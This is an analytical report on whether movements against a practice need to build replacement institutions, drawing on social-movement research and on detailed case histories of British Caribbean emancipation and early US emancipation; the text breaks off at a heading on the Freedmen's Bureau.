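# Do Movements Against a Practice Need to Build Something to Replace It?

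## What the question means and how cases can answer it

A critical movement is a social movement whose main demand is that a society end, block or limit some practice. Examples include campaigns against slavery, alcohol, religious authority, mental asylums and nuclear power, and current campaigns to halt or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Activists and scholars have long disagreed about whether such movements must also build a replacement for what they oppose, but they have usually debated the question one cause at a time.

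Temperance campaigners wanted American saloons closed because of the harm that drink did, but the men who went there also found company and a warm room, and national Prohibition, which took effect in 1920, gave them nowhere else to go. That gap could explain the repeal of 1933, but so could poor enforcement or the government's need for tax revenue in the Depression. People who want to end a practice today would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

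### Terms

A function is what a practice does for those who rely on it, such as supplying labour, company, income, care or energy. The saloon, for example, provided company and a warm room. Calling something a function does not imply approval. Slavery supplied planters with labour, and its opponents had no wish to protect the planters' interests, but the demand for sugar and cotton continued after slavery ended.

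A replacement institution is a lasting organisation, law or custom that takes over a function of the opposed practice. A coffee house that stays open for years and draws the saloon's customers would qualify. An enforcing institution, such as an inspectorate or a naval patrol, upholds a ban without taking over any function of the banned practice. The two are easy to confuse because both have staff and budgets, but a movement that has won a large enforcement agency may still have replaced nothing. When a movement builds no replacement, something else usually takes over the practice's functions. This default replacement often comes from the state, the market or the movement's opponents. The speakeasy, for example, was a default replacement for the saloon.

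"Success" also has three meanings here. Legal success means that a government or other authority adopts the ban, limit or moratorium (a temporary halt, usually with a date or condition for ending it). Practical success means that the practice declines and stays down. Welfare success means that the people the movement spoke for end up better off. A legislature can pass a ban that nobody obeys, and a cheaper product can make a practice fade without any law. A practice can also disappear while the people it harmed move into conditions nearly as bad.

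The claim that movements must build replacements is therefore three claims, about winning a legislative vote, keeping a practice down for decades, and improving people's lives. Campaigners can obviously win a vote without having opened a single school or clinic, but it is much less obvious that they can do the other two without building something. The answer may also depend on whether the practice is entrenched, meaning that many people already rely on it, or new enough that a society can still refuse it.

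### The case for building

Advocates of replacement usually begin by arguing that people who rely on a practice for income or company have a reason to continue it whatever the law says. The more of these people there are, the more a ban costs to enforce. Fewer people have that reason if something else already does the same job tolerably well. A replacement may therefore have much of its effect before a ban passes, by reducing the number of people who would fight it.

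Relapse is a slightly different worry because it concerns people who have already given up the practice. A drinker who has signed the pledge still needs something to do in the evenings, and a country that has closed its reactors still needs electricity. These needs last longer than enthusiasm for the campaign. If the movement hasn't met them, it has to rely on an institution to enforce the change, and its opponents may one day control that institution's budget.

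Those opponents may also create the replacement themselves. When a ban takes effect, the former owners and operators of a practice tend to have the land, buildings and trained staff, so they are well placed to design a default replacement that preserves much of what they had. This kind of concern lies behind W. E. B. Du Bois's idea of "abolition democracy", which held that ending slavery required new institutions for freed people as well as a change in the law.

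Mohandas Gandhi put this reasoning into practice. His method of resistance, satyagraha, combined civil disobedience against British rule with what he called the constructive programme, in which Indians would make their own cloth and salt instead of buying them from the British. Gandhi considered the constructive programme primary and described civil disobedience as "an aid to constructive effort". Home spinning clothed people, as the British mills had, and also deprived those mills of customers, so in this case building an alternative was itself a form of pressure. Later advocates of constructive programmes often point to Egypt, where protesters overthrew President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 but had no institutions ready to take over.

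A related tradition is prefigurative politics. Carl Boggs, the political theorist who coined the term in the 1970s, used it for movements that try to practice the social relations and ways of making decisions that they want for society as a whole. Prefigurative groups build things, but not necessarily replacements. A commune may run itself on perfectly equal terms without taking over any function for people outside it. The Black Panther Party's free breakfasts did both, since they expressed the party's values and fed schoolchildren. Boggs also recognized that such experiments can fail. A central revolutionary authority suppresses some, and others never coordinate beyond their own locality. In still others, leading activists accept a place in the existing order and abandon the original aims.

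### The case against building

The best-developed objection is that building takes effort that a movement needs for fighting. Fuller's textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* summarises the version in Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's *Poor People's Movements*, a study of protest during the Great Depression and of the civil rights and welfare rights movements. Piven and Cloward argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, by withholding the work, rent or obedience that institutions depend on, and that building a mass organisation takes time away from disruption. Organising, in their account, also takes money, which leaders seek from elites, who pay only as long as the organisation helps keep things quiet. From personal experience, Fuller adds the example of a peace group whose one staff member spent most of his time raising money, most of which paid his salary.

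Piven and Cloward had in mind membership organisations, which exist to press demands, but their mechanism probably also applies to a clinic or a coffee house. A clinic has rent to pay and patients who will suffer if a donor withdraws, so its managers have, if anything, stronger reasons to avoid giving offence.

Building can also divide a movement. People who agree on little else can agree that a practice should stop, but that agreement may break down when they discuss what should come next. Even people who share an institution can split over its purpose. Fuller cites a study of a rape crisis centre in which some staff and volunteers saw their task as helping victims of sexual violence, while others saw it as changing the patriarchal structure of society.

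Publishing a design for a replacement also helps defenders of the practice. Until then, the debate is about the practice's record. Afterwards, it is also about the cost and likely defects of an untried scheme, and defenders can demand proof that the scheme works before anything changes, while people continue to suffer under the practice.

Finally, a movement may not need to build a replacement itself. When a ban leaves customers without a product, other people can make money by supplying a substitute. This argument is strong for goods that can be sold at a profit, but much weaker for functions such as caring for people who are ill and poor, who have great need but no money to pay. There may also be little to replace when a practice is new, because few people rely on it yet. Much of the disagreement between the two sides depends on these facts about the particular practice, which cannot be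 deduced from a general theory of movements.

Another possibility is that somebody has to build a replacement, but it need not be the movement that opposes the practice. The sociologist David Hess has studied this division of labour in environmental politics. In a 2006 book, reviewed in *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry* (Martin, 2007), he separated "industrial opposition movements", such as the campaign against nuclear power, from "technology- and product-oriented movements", such as the campaign for renewable energy. He also included movements for local provision of goods and movements for fairer access to them. One reason opposition movements often have no alternative ready, according to Hess, is "undone science": money and power determine which research gets done, so the incumbent technology has decades of funded work behind it and its rivals have comparatively little.

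Product-oriented movements tend to lose control of the product. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) traced how this happened in nutritional therapies, wind energy and open-source software. These movements typically included both advocacy groups and private firms from the start. As the product caught on, large corporations in established industries adopted it and changed its design to suit their existing systems. Disputes then broke out over which design should prevail. By Martin's account, American renewable energy campaigners had hoped for self-reliant communities with their own power supply, but governments and companies ended up running most of the new capacity.

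Whether that counts as replacement depends on the function in question. A utility's wind farm supplies electricity as well as a village's does, but it does nothing for village self-government.

### Why statistics do not settle the matter

None of the standard works on movement outcomes tries to answer this question by comparing a large number of movements that built a replacement with those that did not. The closest is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994) treats as the field's starting point.

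Gamson randomly sampled 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945 and measured their success in two ways. A group gained acceptance if its antagonists came to regard it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It gained new advantages if the people it claimed to represent obtained benefits during the challenge or in its aftermath. Gamson called the outcome a full response if a group gained both, preemption if it gained only new advantages, co-optation if it gained only acceptance, and collapse if it gained neither. According to Fuller, 58 percent of the groups gained at least one of the two. In a separate summary, Fuller reports that 49 percent obtained most or all of the new advantages they sought.

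Gamson found that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, and that centralised, bureaucratic groups also did better. Groups that split did worse. Groups that tried to displace their opponents were also less likely to succeed, and later researchers have confirmed this finding more consistently than most of the others.

Gamson printed his data in full, so several teams could reanalyze them. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used multivariate methods to weigh several factors at once, whereas Gamson's tables had compared them one at a time. They found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. Giugni reports that Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found factors under a group's own control, above all its beliefs and goals, mattered more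 than outside support or the general situation. In 1992 Frey and colleagues ran the analysis on three versions of the sample and again found that groups with displacement goals or internal factions were less likely to win new advantages.

"Displacement" here refers to what a group wants to happen to its opponent, regardless of whether the group has built a substitute for what the opponent does. Fuller gives the examples of firing a boss or replacing a university president, and contrasts them with changing a law while leaving the lawmakers in office. A temperance society that set out to destroy the brewing industry had a displacement goal whether or not it also opened coffee houses. The women's groups that founded shelters for battered women in the 1970s built new institutions without first removing anyone from office. Gamson's result suggests that critical movements face a difficult task,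 since ending a practice often means ending somebody's business, but it provides no evidence either way about whether they need to build a replacement.

Two of Gamson's other findings bear more directly on the question, but they suggest opposite answers. Single-issue groups did better, which suggests that a movement may hurt its chances by adding a programme of construction to its original demand. But groups also did better when they offered selective incentives, meaning benefits that go only to those who take part. A club or mutual-aid fund provides such benefits, so building one may help a movement. Both inferences are speculative.

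The dataset itself is also open to doubt. Giugni's review lists the main complaints, including that trade unions make up a large proportion of the sample and that one group's success probably affected another's. The most serious challenge came from Jack Goldstone, who reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that success depended on the timing of broad national crises, while organisation and tactics had no effect. If Goldstone is right, a movement may win or lose because of whether a crisis arrived, regardless of how much it had built.

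Later work has tended to give weight to both internal and external causes. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, examined 30 episodes from the antinuclear, ecology and peace movements of Italy, Switzerland and the United States between 1975 and 1995. They tested an earlier finding that protest changes policy mainly when it coincides with powerful political allies, favourable public opinion or both, and their results largely supported it. Ecology movements had the most influence and peace movements the least. Giugni and Yamasaki connect this with how closely a demand touches the state's core interests. Their analysis included three conditions, protest, allies and public opinion, but not whether anyone had an alternative source of energy or security to offer.

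The nature of the practice probably matters too. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one animal rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experimentation and the fur trade. The organisation, tactics and political setting were much the same in all four, yet some campaigns succeeded more than others. The comparison was designed to test the influence of culture and identity, so it cannot show that the functions of the four practices explain the different results. It does show that even a good account of the movement cannot fully explain them.

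Most of these studies also cover too short a period to answer this question. Gamson counted benefits won during a challenge and its aftermath, but a practice may return a generation later. Goldstone has since taken up this problem with the sociologist Bert Useem. They use "victory" to mean a concession from the immediate target and "success" to mean a lasting shift among all the groups with a stake, including the public, potential allies and countermovements.

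Their main evidence is a comparison of two student protests against racism in 2015. At the University of Missouri, the president and the campus chancellor resigned. State legislators and many prospective students reacted badly, and within two years the number of new Black students had fallen by 41 percent. At Yale, students wanted the university to rename a college that honoured a defender of slavery. Administrators first refused, then set up a committee to write general principles for renaming, and changed the name after applying them. Black enrolment in the first-year class rose by 27 percent over the comparable period.

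Useem and Goldstone acknowledge that Yale is a rich private university and Missouri a public one that depends on a conservative legislature, so the contrast is weak evidence on its own. Missouri's governing board also created new institutions after the protests, including a diversity officer for the whole university system and a task force on inclusion, but people outside the dispute did not accept the outcome. Useem and Goldstone's account thus suggests that a victory may last because enough other groups have come to accept it, whether or not anything replaces the old practice. This explanation rivals the replacement thesis, but the two could also work together, since people may accept a ban more readily when they have lost little by it.

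### Questions for the cases

Historical cases can follow a practice for decades and show the order of events, which the statistical studies mostly cannot. They also have well-known weaknesses, which Harris (2021) describes in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* for the Sentience Institute, which studies past movements on behalf of animal advocates. One movement's success is only weak evidence that its methods worked, because the success has far more possible causes than a researcher can separate. The evidence becomes stronger only if the same pattern recurs across different movements and settings.

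Four questions make the cases comparable. What function did the practice serve, and for whom? Who offered a replacement, and did it come before the ban, at the same time or long afterwards? What happened to the practice, and to the people the movement spoke for? What else could explain the result?

Answering the second question requires checking dates, because people can credit a law for a change that had already begun. Fuller notes that Black voter turnout in the American South rose dramatically in the civil rights era, but that three-quarters of the increase came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The last question is harder to answer because other forces affect the same outcomes as movements do. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties. Changes in prices and technology also belong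 on the list.

Cases support the replacement thesis if practices tended to return where nobody had taken over their functions and to stay away where somebody had. Cases count against it if a practice stayed away with only an enforcing institution to prevent its return, or with no institution at all. Where the market or the state supplied the substitute, a weaker version of the thesis may hold, in which a replacement has to exist but the movement does not have to build it.

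The six historical cases are the British campaign against slavery, emancipation in the United States, temperance, secular humanism, the closing of the asylums, and opposition to nuclear power. In each, people relied on the practice for something identifiable, and enough time has passed to see what followed. The asylum and nuclear cases also allow comparisons between countries that turned against the same practice under different conditions. The report also covers two current campaigns, one to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and one to keep AI out of particular places such as schools and police forces. Their outcomes are still open, so they can show where the historical lessons might apply but cannot yet test them.

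This selection has biases. All six historical movements grew large enough to attract historians, whereas *Movement Emergence and Success* describes sustained movements as "exceedingly rare events". Campaigns that collapsed early are missing, whether because they had built nothing or because building had exhausted them. The historical cases also come almost entirely from Europe and North America. The most awkward bias is that a practice people abandoned and never missed would not have produced much argument about substitutes, and so was unlikely to make the list. This makes the selection more likely to show that replacement mattered, so any case in which a practice ended without a replacement and did not return should count for more.

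## The British campaign against slavery and the labour systems that followed

Slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies supplied sugar planters with workers who could not leave or bargain over pay. It also determined how enslaved people got food and shelter, since the estates owned their houses and the plots where many of them grew food. Britain banned the trade in captive Africans in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and both bans raised the question of who would grow the sugar. Campaigners had some answers, but those that took effect came mostly from ministers and planters.

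### The campaign and the revolts

The organised campaign began in 1787, when a committee formed in London to work against the slave trade. The chronology in Anthis and Anthis (2017), *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, shows that Parliament acted slowly. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition of the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords postponed the question. In 1806 campaigners secured a narrower wartime law that stopped British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies. A year later Parliament ended the British trade altogether.

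Campaigners deliberately did not challenge slavery itself in these years. Marques (2003) explains in *Seymour Drescher, The Mighty Experiment*, a review of the historian Seymour Drescher's book on emancipation, that they had to convince Parliament that the colonies would not suffer. They therefore argued that the enslaved population could grow through births, which would replace the trade in captives. By the 1820s, official counts showed that the enslaved population was shrinking in most of the West Indies. Campaigners then used their failed prediction as an argument against slavery, since the decline suggested that planters were killing people with hunger and overwork.

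The Royal Navy's West Africa patrol was set up to enforce the ban on the slave trade, but for decades it was weak. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Emancipation* describes a squadron of six old ships that could watch only part of the coast and stop only vessels with captives already on board. The navy released about 35,000 captives in the 1830s, but traders kept supplying Brazil and Cuba, where planters still wanted to buy. Brazil's trade ended only after 1850, when its own government suppressed it under pressure from British warships. The patrol also supplied some labour. Most of the people it released went to work in Freetown, in Sierra Leone, and others went to the British Caribbean as "apprentices".

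In 1823 campaigners founded the London Anti-Slavery Society and turned to slavery itself, at first hoping to end it by stages. The Commons agreed that year that the colonies should improve conditions as a step towards freedom, but the colonies with their own legislatures refused. When the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, presented the government's plan for emancipation in May 1833, he told the Commons that ministers had sent these legislatures eight draft bills in 1826. He said that no colony had adopted any of them, or even banned the flogging of women (Hansard, *Ministerial Proposition for the Emancipation of Slaves*). Anthis and Anthis conclude from such episodes that small reforms tend to build momentum for abolition when the industry fails to carry them out.

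Enslaved people also applied pressure. In Saint-Domingue they had freed themselves by revolution and founded Haiti in 1804. Others rebelled in Demerara, on the South American mainland, in 1823, and in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Marques, following Drescher, says Parliament acted because the Jamaican revolt raised fears for the colonies' safety and the British public sent some 5,000 petitions. King's Collections' *Emancipation* adds the Reform Act of 1832 and the election after it, which changed the make-up of the Commons. These events came so close together that nobody can measure their separate effects. All of them were forms of political pressure, and none offered planters a new source of labour.

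The historian Eric Williams gave the movement much less credit, arguing in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline and had become a burden on an industrial economy. Drescher re-examined the trade statistics Williams had used and found that West Indian trade had reached record levels in the decades before 1807. The decline began only after 1820, and Drescher attributes it to the ending of the slave trade. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a practice that was still profitable, which makes this case a hard test for any theory of how movements succeed.

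### What the abolitionists built

The most ambitious alternative was the settlement for free Black people that British abolitionists backed in Sierra Leone from 1787. They hoped it would show that Europeans could trade with Africa for crops instead of captives. According to Marques, the colony failed economically and commercially, and its population did not thrive. Its supporters blamed the nearby slave trade and the wars with France. The failure gave defenders of slavery an example to cite, so Sierra Leone probably hurt the case for a ban more than it helped. The colony later became useful as the place where the navy landed the people it had freed.

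After the Commons rejected a bill against the slave trade in 1791, several hundred thousand people are thought to have given up West Indian sugar, and some grocers sold Indian sugar as a substitute not grown by slaves. For consumers, this was a complete replacement. The boycott cannot have hurt planters much, because West Indian trade was still growing. Anthis and Anthis conclude that consumer action is best used to draw attention to a political campaign, and that it needs a specific symbol such as sugar. The boycott fits that description. It gave people who had no vote, including most women, a way to act against slavery at home every day.

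Mission chapels and schools did more for the ban, though not in the way their founders intended. Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, led the Jamaican revolt of 1831 and used religious meetings to organise it. White colonists retaliated by wrecking chapels and arresting missionaries, including William Knibb, who then travelled to Britain and spoke for immediate emancipation. The chapels gave enslaved people a place to organise and the British public witnesses it trusted, but they did not replace anything that slavery provided to planters.

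Free villages came too late to affect the vote. Freed people built most of them after 1838, often by pooling money to buy bankrupt estates, and in Jamaica missionaries helped them acquire land. Country Studies, a reference series from the US Library of Congress, reports that Jamaica had 2,014 Black freeholders in 1838, over 7,800 in 1840 and over 50,000 by 1859. In Antigua, 15,644 people lived in 67 villages by 1858. The villages replaced the houses and planting grounds that estates had provided for their workers. They made matters worse for the planters, because a family with its own land could refuse a bad wage.

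### The promise that free labour would pay

Abolitionists also had an argument that did not require them to build anything to replace slavery. Adam Smith had written in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that free people work more productively than slaves. From the 1820s campaigners used Smith's authority to promise that the same people would produce more sugar for wages than they had as slaves. Stanley called the government's plan a "mighty experiment". In *The Mighty Experiment*, Drescher (2002) argues that politicians, officials and scholars did come to treat emancipation as a test of free labour, and that the language of social science helped to calm the debate by giving both sides common ground.

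Few of them seem to have been confident of the result. Drescher points out that Smith never stated plainly that planters would profit by freeing their slaves, and that later economists such as David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus said almost nothing to support the idea. The available evidence was also poor. Haiti had been the largest sugar exporter of the eighteenth century, but it almost stopped exporting sugar within a few decades of its revolution. Stanley replied that Haiti "had proved nothing at all". Leading abolitionists themselves opposed sudden freedom because they thought people recently taken from Africa needed time to learn habits of wage work. Henry Taylor, a Colonial Office official who favoured abolition, later admitted he had doubted that freed people would stay on the plantations for any wage planters could afford.

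Marques objects that economists' silence is risky evidence, because they may have thought the superiority of free labour too obvious to need defending. In 1788, when an MP reissued a pamphlet defending slavery on economic grounds, some of the farming press thought it not worth answering. Guelzo, reviewing the same book by Drescher in *Free to Do What?*, reads it as showing that faith in free labour drove emancipation in spite of the evidence. The reviewers disagree about how much abolitionists believed their own promise about free labour, but both think Drescher showed that emancipation was not a sound business decision.

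The promise probably helped to make emancipation look safe, but it is unlikely to have won the vote. Unrest in the colonies and agitation at home had grown between 1823 and 1833, but nothing had happened to make free labour look more profitable. Stanley's speech put public feeling first. He told the Commons that the country had a religious conviction that "things wrong in principle cannot be good in practice", and that no minister could ignore it. By the middle of June, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week*, the Commons had adopted his resolutions by large majorities and not one member had openly defended slavery. Members were arguing about the terms. Those terms would force freed people to stay in the cane fields, which suggests that members doubted wages would be enough to keep them there.

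### Apprenticeship and compensation

Parliament replaced slavery with compulsory labour that had an end date. It considered four schemes and chose Stanley's, which James Stephen the younger, a Colonial Office lawyer from an abolitionist family, turned into a bill in 48 hours. Stanley first proposed a term of twelve years, but Parliament cut this to six at most.

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, in the Irish Statute Book, made every registered slave aged six or over an "apprenticed labourer" on 1 August 1834. Former owners kept the right to their apprentices' labour and could sell that right or leave it in a will. Field workers owed up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week until August 1840 at the latest. Domestic servants and others who did not work on the land would be free by August 1838. In return, employers had to keep supplying food, clothing, lodging and medical care, or enough land and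 time for apprentices to grow their own food. Apprentices could buy their freedom early at an appraised price. Up to 100 salaried magistrates would supervise the system for the Crown.

Apprenticeship thus preserved the planter's labour supply and the worker's subsistence for a few years. Younger children became free at once, but a magistrate could bind a destitute child to the mother's employer until age 21.

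Parliament also paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Owners filled in forms that classified enslaved people by their work and assigned them a value. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* notes that the government did not finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015. John Gladstone, father of the future prime minister, received more than £100,000 for about 2,500 people. Compensation made up for owners' lost property but did not supply workers for their fields. It also did little to finance a new system of labour, because many owners invested the money in British bonds and property or used it to repay old debts.

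In Jamaica, where about half of all the people enslaved under British rule lived, almost nobody liked apprenticeship. King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* reports that planters resented the 60 or so special magistrates and that apprentices wanted to be free. Apprentices who refused to work came before local magistrates, many of them planters, who could sentence them to flogging or the treadmill. An official inquiry into abuses took evidence from apprentices, including James Williams, and concluded that the treadmill in one parish was "an instrument of torture". Joseph Sturge, a Quaker campaigner, published Williams's story, and abolitionists organised a new round of pamphlets and petitions. An 1838 court ruling that estate craftsmen did not count as apprentices added to the confusion. The colonies gave up apprenticeship, and all remaining apprentices became free on 1 August 1838.

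The campaigners' victory over apprenticeship removed the only replacement for slavery that Parliament had built, and they had nothing of similar size to put in its place. The Barbados law that ended apprenticeship, transcribed by the University of New Brunswick, barred estates from evicting workers for only three months, until 1 November, except for misconduct. After that, a family that stopped working for a planter could lose its home.

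The Act allowed colonies to shorten apprenticeship, and Antigua's legislature skipped it entirely, freeing everyone in August 1834. Sturge toured the island with Thomas Harvey, and in *The West Indies in 1837* they described an estate that had produced 212 hogsheads (large casks) of sugar under free labour, 60 more than its average for the previous twenty years. They were campaigning against apprenticeship, and they acknowledged that this estate had rain while most of the island had drought. Still, Antigua avoided the collapse that planters elsewhere had predicted.

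Antigua's planters had good reason to expect this. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) points out that planters in Antigua and Barbados owned nearly all the cultivable land, so freed people had little choice but to work for them. Antigua therefore shows that apprenticeship was unnecessary where land was scarce, but not what immediate freedom would have done in Jamaica, where people could move to the hills.

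### Sugar after slavery

Jamaica and Barbados tested the same law under opposite conditions. Sheridan, in *Changing Sugar Technology and the Labour Nexus in the British Caribbean, 1750-1900*, gives average yearly output in tons:

| Period | Barbados | Jamaica |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1824–33 (slavery) | 14,838 | 68,465 |
| 1834–38 (apprenticeship) | 20,309 | 54,225 |
| 1839–46 | 15,652 | 33,431 |
| 1847–56 | 28,622 | 27,474 |
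| 1857–66 | 36,367 | 25,168 |
| 1887–96 | 54,667 | 20,891 |

Barbados had a few bad years after 1838, which Sheridan attributes to drought and labour unrest, and then grew far more sugar than it ever had under slavery. In Jamaica, output halved and kept falling. Sugar was in trouble there before emancipation, since the number of estates had dropped from 859 in 1804 to 646 in 1834, and many owners were absent and in debt. Even so, the timing of the steepest fall points to labour as a cause. Shipments from the whole British West Indies to Britain dropped from about 3.5 million hundredweight in 1838 to 2.2 million in 1840, over the first two years of full freedom.

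Planters could not simply raise wages to bring people back. Emmer argues in *The Big Disappointment* that many freed people wanted only a limited amount of cash, so higher wages let them earn it in fewer days and spend more time on their own land. Jamaican planters told visitors that their workers were too independent, while the workers complained that planters paid late or could not pay at all. Both complaints could be true, because a heavily mortgaged estate had little money to compete for labour.

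Import duties had protected these estates from slave-grown sugar, but in 1846 Parliament began to remove that protection. Sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil became cheaper for British consumers. The change ruined dozens of British merchant houses and gave the colonies another reason to look for cheap labour abroad.

### Indentured labour

Planters recruited indentured workers from India, Madeira and China, and Indians soon became the largest group. An indentured worker signed a contract to work for a fixed term in return for a wage and, usually, passage overseas. In an article for the American Historical Association (2026), Eamonn Bellin counts 23,000 Indian arrivals in the British West Indies in the 1840s, more than 100,000 over the next two decades and almost 300,000 between 1870 and 1917.

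Trinidad took about 145,000 of the Indian indentured workers and Jamaica 21,500, according to Country Studies. Grenada, St Vincent and St Lucia received fewer than 6,000 between them, and most of the rest went to British Guiana. British Guiana also brought in more than 14,000 Chinese workers between 1853 and 1879. About 32,000 indentured Africans reached the British West Indies between 1841 and 1867. Barbados had little need for indentured workers because it had plenty of labour and no spare land.

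Indentured labour was fully a default replacement, since planters and colonial governments designed it after the movement had won. Abolitionists restrained it at first. John Scoble exposed the abuse of Indian workers on John Gladstone's estates in Guiana and helped to stop an early trial of the system, and James Stephen wrote an 1838 code that limited contracts to one year. Colonial laws of the 1850s extended them to five years. Governors could assign workers to particular plantations, and workers who left the estate or seemed to be shirking risked fines or prison. Guiana raised its sugar output on these terms in the 1840s and 1850s despite falling prices.

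Historians disagree about whether to call this system slavery. Hugh Tinker titled his 1974 history of the migration *A New System of Slavery*, a comparison already familiar in the nineteenth century. Joseph Beaumont, a colonial judge, described the Guianese system in 1871 as "rooted upon slavery". Emmer considers this view condescending because it assumes that recruiters fooled more than a million Asians for most of a century, and cites research showing that Indians in the Caribbean generally lived better than they had at home. After the first years of immigration they also had lower death rates, and over time they acquired savings and land. Close to three-quarters of them stayed for good.

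Much of this evidence concerns how migrants fared over a lifetime, whereas the critics were mainly describing life under the contract. Someone could choose to migrate and eventually prosper, but still have spent five years under an employer who could have them jailed for leaving. Most stayed, which shows that they preferred the Caribbean to going back, but not that they understood the terms when they signed. Indenture differed from slavery in ways that mattered to the workers, above all because it ended and their children did not inherit it. But it gave planters back much of the control over labour that they had lost with emancipation.

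The people who had been enslaved bore part of the burden of the labour system that followed. Freed workers in Guiana struck for three months in 1847–48 against falling wages and lost, partly because most Indian and Madeiran workers did not join them. The colony then financed immigration with an import tax on food, which Bellin notes fell on African and Indian workers alike.

### Three kinds of success

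The movement won legislation twice without building an alternative source of plantation labour. In 1833 the state supplied the replacement, and compensation made it easier for owners to accept. Dippel and colleagues report that a few colonies even welcomed emancipation because of the compensation. Since no one in the Commons would defend slavery, the ban might have passed on harsher terms for owners, but it would probably have taken longer. The case therefore supports the weaker claim that somebody may have to offer a replacement before a legislature will ban an entrenched practice.

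Slavery did not return to these colonies, even in Jamaica, where free labour failed to restore the sugar industry. Guelzo recounts that by the 1850s slaveholders elsewhere were calling the British experiment a failure, yet Parliament did not reverse it. This counts against the idea that a ban must collapse if nothing takes over the function of the banned practice. Planters could not restore slavery without Britain's consent, and freed people had strong reason to resist. The success was narrower in the empire as a whole, since the 1833 Act did not cover the East India Company's territories and British officials used forced labour in Africa from the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

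Welfare is the hardest outcome to judge. Ending the sale of human beings was an enormous gain by itself, but other conditions differed widely between colonies after emancipation. Emmer believes that freed people who left the plantations gained independence but lost income, schooling and years of life. This is conjecture because, as Emmer concedes, no records of their incomes or death rates survive.

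Dippel and colleagues have better evidence on wages, drawn from official records for 14 sugar colonies between 1838 and 1913. Wages jumped after emancipation but had fallen back by 1848. They attribute the fall to planters using laws, courts and police to keep people from farming for themselves, though the sugar crisis of the late 1840s may also have contributed. Over the longer period, they estimate that wages fell by 24 percent where sugar remained dominant. Where it collapsed, they estimate that wages rose by 20 percent and imprisonment fell by about half. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes wrecked the plantations and many owners left. Freed people took up land and raised livestock, and within 20 years wages relative to those in Barbados had risen to about 2.7 times their earlier level.

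Owning land thus helped freed people more than either of the systems that replaced slavery for the planters. Parliament gave them no land, so they had to make up for it by building their own villages. Congress would largely repeat Parliament's failure to provide land in the United States.

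## Emancipation in the United States: land, schools and the Freedmen's Bureau

Slavery in the United States ended through war. The Confederacy surrendered in the spring of 1865, and that December the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country. The slaveholders' army had lost, so Congress did not need to win them over with compensation, as Parliament had. But Congress made no general provision for how some four million freed people would live, and the help they received varied from place to place. Some counties had federal soldiers, a relief office and a school, while others had none. In one territory, a treaty gave freed people a right to land. Economists have used these differences to estimate the effect of each kind of help.

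Abolitionists disagreed about whether the Thirteenth Amendment completed their work. In May 1865 William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that "slavery is not abolished until the black man has the ballot". The members voted to continue, and the society closed in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. By then the federal government had largely given up on distributing land to freed people.

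### A ban without land

Freed people wanted land above all, because a family with its own farm did not have to work under a white supervisor. In March 1865 Congress created the Bureau of Refugees, Freedmen, and Abandoned Lands, usually called the Freedmen's Bureau, and authorised it to divide abandoned and confiscated Confederate land into 40-acre plots, which freed people could rent and eventually buy. President Andrew Johnson soon undid the plan by pardoning thousands of wealthy Confederates, which restored their estates and dispossessed Black farmers (Collins, Holtkamp and Wanamaker, *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation*, 2024).

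Congress tried again in 1866 with the Southern Homestead Act, which opened public land in five states to settlers. *Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (Miller, 2010) reports that only about 4,000 Black people had applied by October 1869, or 0.27 percent of the Black population of those states. Much of the land was poor, and applicants had to travel to a land office, often pay a surveyor, and supply their own tools, seed and animals. About 3,000 of the applications came from Florida, where officials had promised rations to Black homesteaders who fenced at least ten acres. A legal right to land was of little use to people who could not feed themselves until the first harvest, and many of the homesteads failed after Congress decided to close the Bureau's operation in Florida, which effectively ended the rations.

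Southern legislatures designed their own replacement for slavery, the Black Codes, which Chyn, Haggag and Stuart (2024) describe in *Inequality and Racial Backlash*. Some states required Black workers to sign year-long contracts, fined employers who offered work to anyone already under contract, and stopped Black people from renting land in towns. The codes served planters much as apprenticeship had in the British colonies, but they had no end date. Congress overrode many of them with the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and the Reconstruction Acts that began in 1867.

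Sharecropping lasted much longer. A landowner assigned a family a plot and took a large share of the crop, and the family typically supplied only its labour. This gave freed people more independence than working in gangs, but it kept the estates intact and most of their workers landless. *The Geography of Opportunity after the Civil War* (Collins and Holtkamp) found that Black men who lived in cotton-growing counties in 1870 were far less likely to own property in 1900 than Black men elsewhere, a gap it links to sharecropping. Among white men the difference was small or absent.

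Convict leasing was the harshest of these default replacements. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states rented prisoners to railway companies, mines and plantations. Vagrancy laws helped keep up the supply of prisoners. Because employers leased prisoners rather than buying them, they lost little if one died. Alabama, the last state to lease convicts, stopped in 1928. Leasing involved far fewer people than sharecropping, but the threat of arrest probably helped employers control many others.

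### What the Freedmen's Bureau did

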